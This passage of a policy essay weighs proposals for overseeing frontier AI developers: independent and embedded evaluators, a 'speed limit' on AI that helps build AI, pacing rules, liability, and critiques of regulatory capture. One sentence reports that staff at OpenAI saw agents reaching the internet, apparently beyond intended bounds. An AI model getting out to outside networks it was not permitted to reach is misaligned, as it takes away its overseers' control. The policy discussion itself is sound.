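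There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are paid matters. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limits, and the factories then polluted less.

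A draft bill that Anthropic offered to members of Congress in October would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would prevent a crude bribe, but it would not stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being hired again, which is the problem the Gujarat reforms addressed.

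### Amodei's plan for evaluators and a power to stop

Amodei's November essay combines several of these arrangements. It proposes five principles for a law, and Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps toward them. Parekh summarizes most of the legal proposals, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's new waiting period.

| Principle | What a law would require | What Anthropic does now |
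|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or by testers it licenses; the government could block a release or a training run | Lets outsiders test some models, but they cannot block anything |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with an employee's access, who check that safety practices work as described | Has started working with some |
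| Speed limit on AI that improves AI | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | No model above a set level of capability without safeguards to match | Has put off training its next model by six weeks |

Parekh observes that the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train, because an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. Anthropic's October draft was much more cautious and would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind in six weeks,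 or the essay may go further than the company's lobbying, and the wording of the next draft will show which.

The embedded evaluators follow the model of bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners and see hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter. Nothing on that scale exists for AI. Three large American banks still failed in 2023, and Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, writes that virtually everyone put considerable blame on supervision.

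*Unsafe at any AUC* recounts how Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank badly, and responded by changing the model's assumptions. When the bank collapsed, the Federal Reserve's examiners had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The examiners had access and had found problems, but they had not made the bank fix them in time. Evaluators at an AI company could fail in the same way unless someone is required to act on their findings by a fixed date.

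David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would gain from rules that small ones can't afford. The arithmetic supports him if every company has to follow the same rules. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 40 percent for one with $50 million.

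A law can exempt small companies, as California's stricter rules do. But VandeHei and Allen note that some AI safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption for startups would not cover those models. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore weak against rules that apply only to the largest developers, but much stronger against rules that apply to everyone.

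Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to approval. Amodei wants both, and says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. Europe's stricter product liability rules start on December 9 and will provide some evidence about how well liability works. They will be most useful for harms that are common and easy to trace, and least useful for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible.

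Others accept the need for regulation but distrust those proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he called for everyone to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to decide the solution. The companies' conflict of interest is a good reason for legislators to get advice from people with no stake in them, but it doesn't show that any particular proposal is bad.

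### Whether culture has to come first

The first argument for working on culture before regulation is that officials can know little about what happens inside AI companies. Most of the experts work for the companies, and the dangerous work happens where no official is watching. Staff at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet in May, weeks before anyone outside could have. An inspector who relies on a company's reports learns only what its employees are willing to report. Legislation is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Sacks goes furthest, concluding that safety is up to the developers. He described the fears about AI as "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

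The reply is that competition weakens a good culture unless the same rules bind every rival. Anthropic's waiting period illustrates the problem, because it is less than a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The Straits Times reports that the delay could get longer, and a company might reasonably begin with a short trial. Still, a developer that waited three months while its rivals did not would risk losing its lead and much of its influence over how others behave.

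A government also cannot simply order companies to have a better culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of appointing an official critic to question a project's safety. In experiments, devil's advocates had little effect when the rest of the group regarded their dissent as an exercise. A critic who lacks independence, information, protection from reprisals or influence over the decision provides only the appearance of scrutiny. A regulator that counted critics would find one at every company but not learn whether anyone listened to them.

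Officials can do useful work before their expertise matches the companies'. They could require that named staff be able to halt a training run, protect those staff from dismissal, and make companies show evaluators, before training a model, how they will contain it. Inspectors can check these things today. The resulting reports would also give officials some of the experience they would need to judge the models themselves. Similarly, the FDA's predecessors gained three decades of practice inspecting medicines already on sale before Congress let the agency refuse one.
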